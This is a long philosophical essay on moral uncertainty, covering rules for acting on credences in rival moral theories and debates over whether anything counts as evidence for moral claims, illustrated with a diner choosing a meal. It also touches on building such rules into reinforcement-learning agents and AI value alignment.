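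Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, suggest fixing this by measuring the spread only among options that are not dominated. An option is dominated if some other option is at least as good under every theory and better under at least one. This excludes the foie gras, but adding an undominated dish could still change how the diner ranks the others.

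### Theories that only rank

Some moral theories rank acts from better to worse without specifying how much worse one act is than another. These theories have no standard deviation, so variance normalisation cannot apply to them. MacAskill and colleagues treat such cases like an election in which the theories are the voters. MacAskill had earlier defended a version of a voting rule called the Borda count. Under each theory, an option earns one point for every option ranked below it and half a point for every option tied with it. We then multiply the points from each theory by our credence in that theory and add up the results.

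For Kira's dinner, suppose that Vertebrate Welfare ranks the linguine first, Animal Welfare ranks the curry first, and both rank the pork pie last. The linguine scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.4, while the pie and the curry score 0.8 each, so Kira should choose the linguine.

The Borda count discards information about stakes even when theories provide it. If the diner can choose meat, eggs or a vegetarian meal, the options score 1.6, 1 and 0.4, so the meat wins. The count ignores that the eggs are almost as good as the vegetarian meal under A.

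Near-duplicates also affect the result. If the restaurant adds four more egg dishes, each slightly worse than the original under both theories, the original egg dish scores 5 points and the meat 4.8. The diner should then choose the original egg dish, although the new dishes give the diner no reason to reconsider.

### Which rules are consistent

Harsanyi's theorem, which Hänni and Popper apply to moral theories instead of people, gives one test of these rules. If the theories' rankings and the diner's own ranking meet the theorem's premises, the diner must rank options by a weighted sum of the choiceworthiness each theory assigns them, with fixed, non-negative weights.

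My Favourite Theory passes this test, with weight 1 on B and 0 on A. Expected choiceworthiness passes with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The theorem doesn't determine which weights are correct, and changing a theory's scale has the same effect as changing its weight.

A single dinner isn't enough to show that the diner is inconsistent, because B's weight could be more than nine times A's if the diner orders the meat, and less if the diner abstains. But if the weights stay the same across choices, a diner who strictly prefers the meat to the vegetarian meal must also prefer a dish that gives the same pleasure with half the harm to the animal.

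### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the theories as parties to a negotiation. Each has a fallback, called its disagreement point, which is what it would get if the talks failed. They use a solution from the mathematician John Nash, weighted by credence. For the diner, it selects the option with the highest value of

(u_A − d_A)^0.2 × (u_B − d_B)^0.8

where u is the option's choiceworthiness under a theory and d is that theory's disagreement point. Multiplying all of B's numbers by ten multiplies every option's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same and the theories need no common scale.

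It is unclear what the disagreement point should be, since there is no real negotiation that could break down. One possibility is the value each theory gives to its worst option on the menu, which is −90 for A and 0 for B. The rule also allows lotteries between meals. If the diner orders the meat with probability q and the vegetarian meal otherwise, the score is (90(1 − q))^0.2 × (10q)^0.8, which is highest at q = 0.8, so the diner should choose by a lottery with an 80% chance of meat. If the egg dish is available, it scores about 12.9, compared with 9.4 for the lottery, so the diner should order the eggs.

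Hänni and Popper show that when theories bargain over each decision separately, no single weighting of the theories may fit all the results. Take two theories with equal credence and a disagreement point of 0 for both. In one decision, the options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the first number is the value under the first theory. Nash's solution is a 50% chance of each. For someone who maximises a weighted sum, this lottery is worth the average of the two options, so it is a best choice only if they are equally good, which requires the theories to have equal weights. In another decision, the options are worth (2, 0) and (0, 1). Nash's solution is again a 50% chance of each, but now the options are equally good only if the second theory has twice the weight of the first, so no positive weights fit both decisions.

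Hänni and Popper conclude that the Nash solution is not a rational way to make several decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also note that it violates independence, but don't think this is an objection in itself, because any rule that really differs from expected choiceworthiness must break some condition of expected utility theory.

Their own objection is more practical. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also choose between giving money to reduce the risk of human extinction and giving it to homeless people. She divides her credence equally between a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. The table lists the utilitarian values first, then the common-sense ones.

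| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats these as two separate decisions, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 under both theories. If she considers all four combinations together, she can reduce extinction risk and let two die, which is worth 9 under both. Deciding everything together would solve this problem, but nobody can consider every choice in a lifetime at once.

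Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also discuss James, who wants to split a charity budget between poverty and animal welfare. If the good done under each theory rises in proportion to spending, then under the Nash solution splitting the budget is no better than a suitably weighted lottery that gives the whole sum to one cause. Most people who want to split the money would not be equally happy with the lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of expected choiceworthiness with normalised scales.

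### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) proposed that people imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. He called this a metaphor that was not literally correct but seemed roughly right. In Newberry and Ord's more specific version, the delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will pick the winning option, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

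Because the delegates falsely believe that a lottery will decide the vote, even a large majority has a reason to compromise. Its members believe that a small group could otherwise win with an option the majority hates. In Kira's case, 60 of 100 delegates strongly oppose the pork pie and 10 strongly oppose the linguine. Nobody strongly opposes the curry, so Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on it. Their guess is plausible, but the parliament might choose a different meal under other assumptions about the delegates' bargaining skills.

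The parliament's choices can also go in a circle. Suppose three theories have equal credence and rank three options, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so a parliament that decides between one pair at a time has no stable favourite. Bundling the decisions helps, but brings back Jenny's problem of having to consider everything at once.

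*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) explores a related method, in which agents representing each theory receive shares of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in the theory and then bargain. This works most naturally when the resources can be divided, as when a donor gives 20% of her budget to one cause and 80% to another. It applies less naturally to choices with no middle option, such as whether to kill an animal.

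### Tiny credences in enormous stakes

Under expected choiceworthiness, a theory that the diner barely believes can determine the choice. Suppose the diner has credence 0.001 in a further theory, on which killing an animal for food has a value of −1,000,000. That theory alone contributes −1,000 to the expected choiceworthiness of the meat, far more than the 10 units of pleasure can offset. If a theory gives an act infinite disvalue, any credence above zero in that theory rules out the act, unless another theory gives the same act infinite value, in which case the act's expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

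Philosophers call this fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost certain that insects cannot suffer. She has read that about 10^19 of them are alive at any time, at least a hundred billion times the number of humans. Because her credence that they can suffer is far above one in a hundred billion, she devotes nearly all her time and money to insects. (Her uncertainty is partly about facts, but the same arithmetic applies to the claim that insect suffering matters.)

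One reply is that low credences in serious wrongs sometimes should matter. Someone who is almost certain of consequentialism may still reasonably refuse to kill a person for a somewhat greater benefit, because they have a lingering doubt that killing is gravely wrong. It is hard to explain why this person is sensible and Heiyau isn't. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note two proposals from the debate about uncertain facts: putting an upper limit on value, or allowing zero credence in sufficiently outlandish hypotheses. Either would stop tiny credences in enormous stakes from dominating the calculation, but both require a cut-off that is hard to justify.

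Changing the decision rule also helps limit fanaticism. Normalising each theory's scale prevents a theory from gaining influence just by using large numbers. The Nash solution is more resistant to fanaticism than expected choiceworthiness, but it is still vulnerable because even a likely theory has a weak bargaining position if its disagreement point is terrible.

Avoiding fanaticism creates other problems, however. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's result about uncertainty over facts, which shows that any approach either gives tiny probabilities of enormous stakes too much influence, is too timid, or violates transitivity. A timid approach can reject even an arbitrarily large increase in a possible benefit if the chance of getting it falls slightly. Newberry and Ord accept that the moral parliament avoids fanaticism partly by violating transitivity.

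### Whether moral uncertainty matters

All these rules assume that what the diner should do depends on the diner's credences in moral theories. The philosophers Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson reject that assumption. They can accept that uncertainty about facts matters, and therefore that a doctor who can't tell which of two pills is fatal should prescribe neither. But on their view, the diner ought not to order the meat if theory A is true, however small the diner's credence in A, and a credence of 0.2 in A gives the diner no moral reason to abstain if theory B is true.

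Harman's case draws on the idea that moral ignorance does not generally excuse people. If people ought to act on their moral credences, a slave owner who is certain that slavery is permissible seems to be doing what he ought to do. A defender of the rules can answer that the relevant credences are those he should have, given the evidence, rather than those he does have. MacAskill and colleagues leave both interpretations open. The defender's answer depends on the claim that the evidence counts against slavery, and philosophers dispute what evidence for a moral claim would be.

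Weatherson objects that good people avoid harming animals because they care about animals, not to avoid whatever turns out to be wrong. Someone who abstains from meat in case eating it is wrong seems to care about morality in the abstract, which critics call moral fetishism. But that person could be moved by the thought that the animal's suffering may matter, which is a concern for the animal. And if people don't yet know what matters, wanting to find out and act accordingly seems admirable rather than fetishistic.

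Part of the dispute is about the word "ought". Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that in one sense people ought simply to do what the true moral theory requires, but they assume that in another sense people ought to be guided by their credences. Opponents of Harman and Weatherson can point out that "do what the true theory requires" doesn't help a diner who doesn't know which theory is true. That shows that the diner needs guidance, but not that any of the rules gives moral guidance. A diner who is also unsure which rule to follow faces the same problem again.

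### Building the rules into machines

Engineers who want a machine to act under moral uncertainty have to choose a rule for it to follow. Ecoffet and Lehman, at Uber AI Labs, made an early attempt in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward function, which gives each state or action a number. Ecoffet and Lehman gave their program a reward function and a fixed credence for each moral theory, and tested it on trolley problems in small grid worlds.

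In their first method, Nash voting, every theory had the same budget of votes to spend over a series of decisions. The program multiplied each theory's votes by its credence and took the action with the highest total. In a single trolley problem, each theory had a reason to spend its whole budget, so the theory with the higher credence won no matter how many people were on the track. With two trolley problems in a row and the stakes of the second unknown, the program's choices became somewhat sensitive to stakes.

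Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In one test, the program could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit X people. The deontological theory counted only harm that the program itself caused.

| | Utilitarian theory | Deontological theory |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

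Diverting the trolley is an obvious compromise when X is large, but apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose it. Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, variance voting, did so when the credences were fairly close. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, Qᵢ(a) is the total choiceworthiness the theory expects from then on if the program takes action a, and μᵢ is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions. The spread σᵢ comes from all the situations the program may meet, not just the current one. This makes the method sensitive to stakes even with two options, since a trolley that threatens ten people counts for more than one that threatens two.

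But variance voting had the foie gras problem. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. The program never chose it, but adding it changed many decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. They related this to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that a voting rule must let one voter decide everything if it involves no chance, respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options. They concluded that designers have to choose which flaws to accept.

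Later work has questioned whether the credences should stay fixed across situations. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a robot in a burning hospital that can save either a patient or a stock of insulin. A blockade makes the insulin precious, but the robot has too little time and computing power to predict how long the blockade will last. Szabo and Modgil therefore lower the credence in utilitarianism when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, and leave it unchanged for saving the patient. (Their credences mainly represent the share of people who support a theory, not one person's degree of belief.)

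They prove that a broad class of rules, including expected choiceworthiness, can then choose an option that every theory ranks below another. Suppose utilitarianism gives the insulin 10 and the patient 9, and a deontological theory gives them 2 and 1. With equal credences, the patient scores 5. If we cut the credence in utilitarianism to a tenth for the insulin only, and rescale the two credences to add up to 1, the insulin scores about 2.7. The robot therefore saves the patient, although both theories favour the insulin.

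Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They don't necessarily consider it a fault. But it would be simpler to treat an unreliable forecast of the blockade as uncertainty about facts, which could lower the expected benefit of saving the insulin without changing anyone's credence in utilitarianism. The robot would then never choose an option that both theories ranked lower.

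*Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (2026) presents a model that reads a text description of a dilemma and divides probability among consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology, using a benchmark of 450 cases. These probabilities could serve as the credences in a decision rule, but they do not determine an act on their own.

*MET* (2026) leaves the choice of rule to a language model. Its prompt gives the model a situation and a list of approaches, including reasoning within the most defensible theory, choosing the most probable answer, maximising expected value and choosing the least harmful outcome. This flexibility could help when some theories provide numbers and others don't. But a model that picks a different rule for each situation could easily make choices that fit no single weighting of the theories, as the Nash bargains did.

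## Whether anything counts as evidence for a moral claim

The decision rules in the previous section take the diner's credences in theories A and B as given. To revise those credences with Bayes' rule, the diner needs evidence, meaning something more likely if one theory is true than if the other is. Philosophers disagree about whether any such evidence exists.

### The proton and the cat

In *Ethics and observation*, Gilbert Harman (1977) accepted that people can test moral principles in one sense, by comparing them with our judgements about cases. One such principle is that it is better to have five people alive and one dead than the reverse. It gives the right result for a doctor who can save either five accident victims or one who is more badly hurt, but the wrong result for a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man for his organs. Harman asked whether those judgements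 are evidence of anything except the psychology of the people who make them.

Gilbert Harman compared two observers. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of charged particles visible, and thinks "There goes a proton." The best explanation of why she thinks so includes a proton that caused the trail. If her training and expectations alone explained the thought equally well, it would not be evidence of a proton. The other observer turns a corner, sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and immediately thinks that this is wrong. What the children did and the observer's moral outlook, which may come from upbringing, explain that thought. Adding that the act really is wrong does not seem to improve the explanation. Even if the children burned the cat because they thought it was wrong, their belief would explain the act whether or not it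 was true.

In Harvard University's *The Explanatory Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout, the argument has five steps:

1. A non-moral fact is evidence for a moral fact only if it entails the moral fact or the moral fact is part of its best explanation.
2. The best explanation of a non-moral fact never includes a moral one.
3. No non-moral fact ever entails a moral fact.
4. So we cannot have evidence for any moral facts.
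5. So there are no moral facts.

The move from line 4 to line 5 is weak, since something can exist without leaving evidence. Line 1 is also too strict. The forecaster's falling barometer is evidence of rain tomorrow, but tomorrow's rain neither follows from the drop nor explains it, because low pressure explains both. A better version of line 1 would require some explanatory link between the evidence and the fact, and a common cause would be enough.

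### Sturgeon's test

The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon attacked line 2. He reasoned that if an assumption is irrelevant to explaining something, that thing would have happened even if the assumption had been false. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) gives three of his examples. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have ordered the murder of the Jews. If slavery had been less bad, the American anti-slavery movement would have grown more slowly. If the children had not been doing anything wrong, the observer would not have thought they were.

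These claims are plausible because an act's moral status cannot change unless something else about the act changes too. For the children to have done nothing wrong, they would have had to do something else, such as stroke the cat, and the observer would not have condemned that. Sturgeon allowed for exceptions. Someone who hates children and thinks any child having fun must be doing something wrong would have condemned them either way, so the wrongness of the act would not explain that person's judgement.

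But we can also apply the test by keeping the facts about the burning cat the same and supposing that burning it is not wrong. The observer would presumably still think it was. Sturgeon accepted this and replied that the same is true of the physicist. If her theory were wildly mistaken and vapour trails did not indicate protons, she would still have seen the trail and thought "proton".

The diner needs this second version of the test because theories A and B agree about what happens to the animal and disagree only about whether it matters. The diner's guilt seems just as likely under either theory. Sturgeon's comparison with physics is partly fair, but a wildly mistaken theory of particles would probably also make false predictions about other experiments, whereas theories A and B make no such predictions on their own.

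Harman replied in 1986 that moral facts could pass Sturgeon's test without explaining anything. If there had been no thunder, there would have been no lightning, and a barn might not have burned down, but the thunder did not start the fire. Similarly, the cruelty of the act could explain both its wrongness and the observer's reaction.

Field (2010) argues that Harman won this exchange and considers another defence for Sturgeon, called program explanation. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, a particular molecule strikes the glass at the decisive moment. The temperature still helps explain the crack, because it ensured that some molecule would do so. Wrongness could likewise help explain a judgement without directly causing it, by ensuring that the act has some feature that leads people to condemn it. But we would need to know which features make acts wrong before we could use such explanations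 as evidence, and the diner's two theories differ on which features those are.

### Evolution and moral belief

In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street raised a different problem for realists, who hold that moral truths are independent of our attitudes. People who cared for their own children left more descendants than people who did not, which can explain why nearly everyone thinks we owe more to our children than to strangers. This explanation works whether or not the judgement is true. If natural selection had nothing to do with moral truths, our values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, but Street thought this a worse scientific explanation than the simpler one about descendants.

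Debunking arguments use the origins of a belief to cast doubt on it. Yeo restates them with likelihoods. He treats the intuition that a claim is true as the evidence, because using the belief itself would risk counting the same thing twice. The table starts from a credence of 0.5 in the claim.

| What we assume about the intuition | Probability of having it if the claim is true | Probability of having it if the claim is false | New credence |
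|---|---|---|---|
| It is a good guide | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| We could easily have lacked it | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| We might well have had it anyway | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| We would have had it either way | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| It tends to mislead | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.27 |

Street's argument is closest to the fourth row. If we would have the intuition with probability 0.95 whether or not the claim is true, a prior of 0.5 gives a new credence of (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.5, and a prior of 0.7 would likewise stay at 0.7. So an argument of this kind removes the support the intuition seemed to provide and leaves a person with their normative prior. It does not show that the claim is false, although Street concluded that our moral beliefs would probably be false if realism were true.

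Realists could avoid the problem by starting with a high prior, but Yeo thinks their opponents need not accept one, because the prior is supposed to be common ground. He also points out that debunking affects only people who trusted the intuition more than its origins justify, so someone who never counted it as evidence has nothing to revise.

Debunking can also target particular beliefs. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, mention François Jaquet's argument that we give other species less weight because of tribal tendencies. Suppose the diner's credence of 0.8 in theory B rests on an intuition that animals don't matter. If those tendencies would have produced the intuition whether or not it was true, the diner should return to the credence in B they had without it.

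### What realists can deny

Some realists deny that selection shaped our moral beliefs as much as Street assumed. Reasoning about their values has led many people to care about strangers in ways that do not obviously help their genes. Street replied that people criticise some of their values by relying on others, so if selection distorted the whole set, reflection would have nothing reliable to start from. That conclusion seems premature if reasoning also uses general abilities, such as spotting contradictions, that work well elsewhere. But consistency alone would not lead people from a badly mistaken set of values to the correct one.

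Naturalists, who think that moral facts are natural facts, can deny that moral truths are independent of what natural selection favoured. If goodness is something like well-being, which our ancestors had reasons to notice, a capacity to detect it could have evolved. The naturalist then has to defend that account of goodness.

A third group accepts Street's account of how our values evolved but denies that a match between those values and moral truth would be a coincidence. David Enoch argues that survival is generally good and that selection pushed us towards beliefs that promote survival, so those beliefs tend to be correct. Erik Wielenberg argues that only a creature with a sophisticated mind can form beliefs about rights, and that any creature with such a mind has rights. Survival or a sophisticated mind would then link our moral beliefs to the moral truth, as low pressure links a falling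 barometer to rain.

In Yeo's model, these replies imply that learning the evolutionary story can itself raise credence in a moral claim. If the credence rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the intuition is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, it stays at 0.6. That may not help much, and Yeo notes that supporters of these replies typically admit the link could be weak. The link also depends on a moral premise such as "survival is good", which selection would have led us to believe whether or not it was true. By contrast, meteorologists can check the link between pressure and rain without assuming anything about tomorrow's weather.

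Street drew an antirealist conclusion. She defends constructivism, the view that moral truths depend on the attitudes of the people who make moral judgements. On this view, a different evolutionary history would have produced different attitudes and therefore different moral truths. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette, where nobody fears that evolution has hidden the truth from us, because our attitudes determine what is true.

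They doubt that constructivists completely escape evolutionary debunking arguments. Suppose moral truth is whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection, and someone thinks that wasting food is always wrong. If they would abandon this belief on learning how it evolved, the evolutionary facts count against it even if constructivism is true. Someone might also debunk constructivism, since it is a philosophical belief too.

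Dale and Saad mainly discuss what debunking arguments imply for giving values to AI systems. Developers who want a system to follow human preferences still have to deal with these arguments, because people may prefer their values to take account of such evidence. A system that saw no debunking arguments in training could also change its goals after encountering one later. Dale and Saad would rather have systems respond too little than too much, because a wrong response could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct one would not make an otherwise dangerous system safe. They suggest a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks that can act only when most or all members agree, and whose members humans can update. This would help only if the members make different mistakes, which is doubtful if they are copies of one model fine-tuned to take different outlooks, as in Dale and Saad's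 toy example. The proposal also assumes that wrongly doing nothing is usually safer than wrongly acting.

### The comparison with mathematics

Numbers cannot affect our eyes, so we cannot see them. If we can still know that 5 + 7 = 12, perhaps we can know moral truths without observing wrongness. Harman answered that physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so observations support mathematics indirectly. He thought that explanations of observations never need purely moral assumptions.

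Evolution seems to provide another contrast. An ancestor who saw two lions enter a cave and one come out would have done well to believe that 2 − 1 = 1, apparently because it is true. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane questions this contrast. The ancestor needed to be right about the lions, and we can describe what happened to them without numbers: a lion came out, and another lion that went in did not. Believing that 2 − 1 = 1 would have been useful as long as it led to correct beliefs about lions, even if numbers did not exist. Someone who debunks moral realism because natural selection did not depend on moral truths may therefore have to debunk mathematical realism too.

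Clarke-Doane thinks the analogy between mathematics and morality fails elsewhere, because accepting every consistent system can settle a mathematical question but leave a practical one open. Geometers once asked whether exactly one parallel to a line passes through a given point. They now study geometries in which this is true and others in which it is false, and can accept both as descriptions of different structures. Mathematicians might treat disputes about the axioms of set theory the same way. A diner could similarly accept that the meal is wrong in theory A's sense and not wrong in theory B's, but would still have to decide what to order.

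Mathematics also has proofs, which let anyone check whether a theorem follows from its axioms. That is a kind of ground truth even for people who disagree about the axioms. Formal ethics can have it too, as the computer proof of Gewirth's argument showed, but the dispute about the meal is about premises.

### Disagreement, agreement and change

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes two sceptical interpretations of moral disagreement. One is that there are no moral facts, only clashing sensibilities. The other is that moral facts exist but vary between social groups. A realist can instead interpret the disagreement as a sign that some people are wrong.

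Sinhababu (2022), in *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, uses disagreement to measure error without deciding who is mistaken. If a way of forming beliefs leads as many people to think that genocide is permissible as to think that it is impermissible, half of those beliefs are false, so the method is no more reliable on that question than a coin toss. He notes that it has been common in history to believe that genocide can be permissible or even obligatory.

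Some disputes of this kind do not count against moral judgement. Two doctors may disagree about offering a treatment only because they disagree about whether it is safe. But sometimes a moral error causes the factual one, as when people who already thought women deserved less convinced themselves that women were less intelligent. The argument also depends on grouping beliefs correctly. If careful reflection and inherited prejudice are different processes, the errors of prejudice do not show that reflection is unreliable.

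Agreement on a moral claim supports it only if that agreement would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. A hundred weather stations that all relay one faulty barometer provide no more evidence than the barometer does. Most human societies condemn murder within the group, but they also share an evolutionary history and a need for cooperation, which could explain their agreement whether or not the moral claim is true.

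Harman's challenge also applies to explanations of moral change. PhilPapers' *Moral Explanations* gives as an example the claim that the injustice of slavery contributed to its demise, but the suffering and resistance of enslaved people might explain slavery's end just as well. If they do, abolition is evidence about how people respond to suffering, but not about whether suffering matters morally.

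In *Choose*, the economist Robin Hanson draws a sceptical conclusion from the pattern of such changes. A rational person cannot expect her credence to rise or fall on average, because if she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she should be more confident already. The forecaster starts with credence 0.3 in rain. There is a 0.38 chance that the barometer will drop, which would raise her credence to about 0.63, and a 0.62 chance that it will not, which would lower it to about 0.10. The average, weighted by these chances, is 0.3, the credence she started with.

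Rational opinion should therefore roughly follow a random walk, in which the next step is unpredictable. Hanson says moral opinion usually doesn't, and that rational updating also fails to explain why cultures differ so much at any one time. A Bayesian should reach the same view whatever order the evidence comes in, yet people who learn about other cultures as adults rarely lose the views they absorbed as children. Hanson sees four options. People can limit their moral claims to their own culture, admit that they did not form their moral views in a Bayesian way, adopt substantial uncertainty that favours no culture, or explain why their own group is an exception.

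His argument from trends is weaker than it looks. The rule limits what a person can expect given her own credences, but credence in a true claim can still rise steadily as evidence accumulates. Scientists' estimates of the age of the Earth rose enormously over two centuries, mostly because of better evidence. The argument has more force against people who can foresee the next change. If the diner expects better moral evidence to lead them to condemn meat in thirty years, they should be more inclined to condemn it now. The forecast gives them no reason to change if they expect the shift to be a matter of fashion.

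### Testing moral judgement on other subjects

Sinhababu offers a way to obtain moral evidence without first assuming any moral claim. The method is to identify the psychological process that produces a moral belief, measure what proportion of the beliefs from that process are true, and, if there is no other evidence, move the credence in the moral belief towards that proportion. The measurement can use non-moral beliefs that the same process produces, for which there is ground truth.

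Sinhababu's model is Galileo's telescope. People could check it against distant objects on Earth, so it was reasonable to trust what it showed of Jupiter's moons long before spacecraft could confirm it. Sinhababu also imagines Ed, who pays to have his head frozen after death because he expects a future society to revive him. Ed admits that this is wishful thinking, and that wishful thinking has misled him about sport, investments and love, but says it has never misled him about frozen heads. Ed should obviously be less confident that he will be revived.

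For a moral case, Sinhababu turns to large numbers. People asked to place a million on a line between a thousand and a billion often put it near the middle, although it belongs almost at the thousand. In a separate study, groups of people said how much they would pay to save seabirds from an oil spill. The median was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If the same poor grasp of large numbers explains both results, we should distrust the feeling that the largest spill is hardly worse than the smallest. (The payments are not ideal evidence of moral judgement, however, since someone with $80 to spare for seabirds might offer it whatever the number.)

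Sinhababu's positive example, which is more ambitious, is a possible case for hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only basic good. Introspection reliably reveals what experiences are like, such as how bright a colour looks, and some philosophers think it also reveals that pleasure is good. If they are right, and if all other basic moral beliefs come from emotional processes that produce widespread contradictions, the evidence would favour hedonism. Sinhababu presents this as a hypothesis to investigate.

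It is hard to identify which process produces the belief that pleasure is morally valuable. Introspection may show only that pleasure feels good to the person having it, and a different process may lead from there to the moral belief. The telescope worked on Jupiter because light from planets behaves like light from ships. We have no comparable explanation of why a process that is accurate about brightness should be accurate about value, however many correct reports about brightness it has produced. Sinhababu replies that induction always risks hidden differences of this kind, and that refusing to generalise would have led people to reject the telescope. His method seems to give stronger grounds for distrusting particular moral judgements, because a process that makes mistakes about numbers is likely to make them in moral judgements that depend on numbers.

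### What each position can use as feedback

A naturalist can treat ordinary facts as evidence for moral claims. The philosopher David Brink argues that the injustice of apartheid helps explain protest and the regime's instability, so social scientists could find evidence of that injustice. If wrongness consists of causing needless suffering, research on farm animals can correct a moral belief about eating meat. But the research cannot confirm that this is what wrongness consists of, so the naturalist needs another argument for that claim.

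Realists who think moral facts are not natural facts rely mainly on intuition, often by analogy with mathematics. They can treat intuitions as noisy data about the moral facts, but they have to assume how noisy the data are.

For a constructivist, the target is what people would value under better conditions, such as full information and consistent reasoning. Showing the diner what happens on the farm and seeing whether their judgement changes provides relevant feedback. This feedback is imperfect because nobody has full information, and different ways of idealising the diner could lead to different answers.

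Error theorists think that no moral judgement is true, so on their view no feedback could make such judgements more accurate. They can still learn whether a moral practice makes people cooperate or suffer, and decide on that basis whether to keep it. Non-cognitivists can also revise their attitudes when they learn new facts about farming, but if moral judgements express attitudes and describe nothing, the only distinctively moral way to correct them is to make them coherent. By R. M. Hare's standard of consistency, a diner who enjoys steak has made a mistake only if they also condemn other people for eating it.

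## Updating moral beliefs on intuitions with Bayes' rule

People who accept moral intuitions as evidence still need to know how far to trust them, and what to do when a plausible theory conflicts with a few of them. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, compares intuitions to readings from an imperfect scientific instrument, and moral theories to curves fitted to those readings. He thinks the same rules of inference apply in ethics and in science.

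### Fitting a curve to imperfect readings

Suppose a student hangs weights of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms from a spring and measures stretches of 2.1, 3.9 and 6.2 centimetres. The spring really stretches 2 centimetres per kilogram, and the rest is measurement error. A straight line with that slope misses all three points slightly but correctly predicts 20 centimetres for 10 kilograms. A quadratic curve passes through all three points but predicts about 36 centimetres. This is called overfitting, because the curve fits the errors as well as the spring's behaviour. The opposite mistake, underfitting, is to choose the simplest curve and ignore the data.

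A moral theory can overfit too. If someone adds an exception to their theory every time it conflicts with an intuition, the theory will eventually match all their intuitions, including the mistaken ones, and may give bad answers in new cases. A theory that overrules some intuitions could be closer to the truth, just as the straight line is closer to the truth about the spring.

To judge which readings to overrule, the student needs an error model, here an assumption about how her measurements depart from the true lengths. Each hypothesis therefore pairs a curve with an error model, and Bayes' rule multiplies the pair's prior by the probability of the readings given that pair. The more error she expects, the more her conclusion depends on her priors. If she knew her readings were exact, she could reject any curve that missed a single point, but if her ruler showed 6 whatever she measured,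 she would have only her priors to go on.

In the running example, the diner has credence 0.2 in theory A and 0.8 in theory B, which gives animals no weight. The diner then has the intuition that animals matter. Suppose this intuition has probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. The new credence in A is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

If the diner trusted the intuition less, and used likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4, the credence in A would rise only to about 0.27.

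### Surviving a counterexample

Beckstead has seen philosophers reject utilitarianism about value mainly because they think no number of headaches could be worse than a death. One might defend them by pointing out that a theory can't be more probable than anything it implies. If an intuition comes from a process that is right 60% of the time, it seems any theory that contradicts it should get a credence of at most 0.4.

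This would be correct if the diner had no other evidence. But suppose the diner starts with equal credence in two theories and has ten independent intuitions, each with a 60% chance of being right. The first theory matches nine of them. The second matches five, including the one the first contradicts. The evidence favours the first theory by (0.6 / 0.4)⁴, or about five to one, so the diner's credence in it rises to about 0.84. Their credence in the intuition it contradicts falls from 0.6 to about 0.16.

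Critics of utilitarianism could reply that they have many counterexamples, since they can replace the headaches with sprained ankles or mild colds. Beckstead answers with an analogy about two compasses. The first is often wrong, but its errors are independent and average out, so anyone who reads it enough times can find north. The second has a needle set to swing around the direction the first compass showed in a single reading, so reading it again mostly repeats the error in that reading. Variations on the headache case may likewise repeat one mistake, so he thinks counterexamples of several different kinds are much stronger evidence than many of the same kind.

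Beckstead makes an exception for counterexamples that reveal something the theory's supporters had overlooked. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare, may appeal to people who value quality of life over numbers. In a case from Parfit, some people suffer terribly, and we can add many others who suffer slightly less. Adding them raises the average, so the theory implies that it is an improvement. People who liked the theory were probably thinking of happy lives when they formed their view, and they are very confident that adding miserable lives makes things worse. Beckstead thinks a case like this can be enough to reject a theory.

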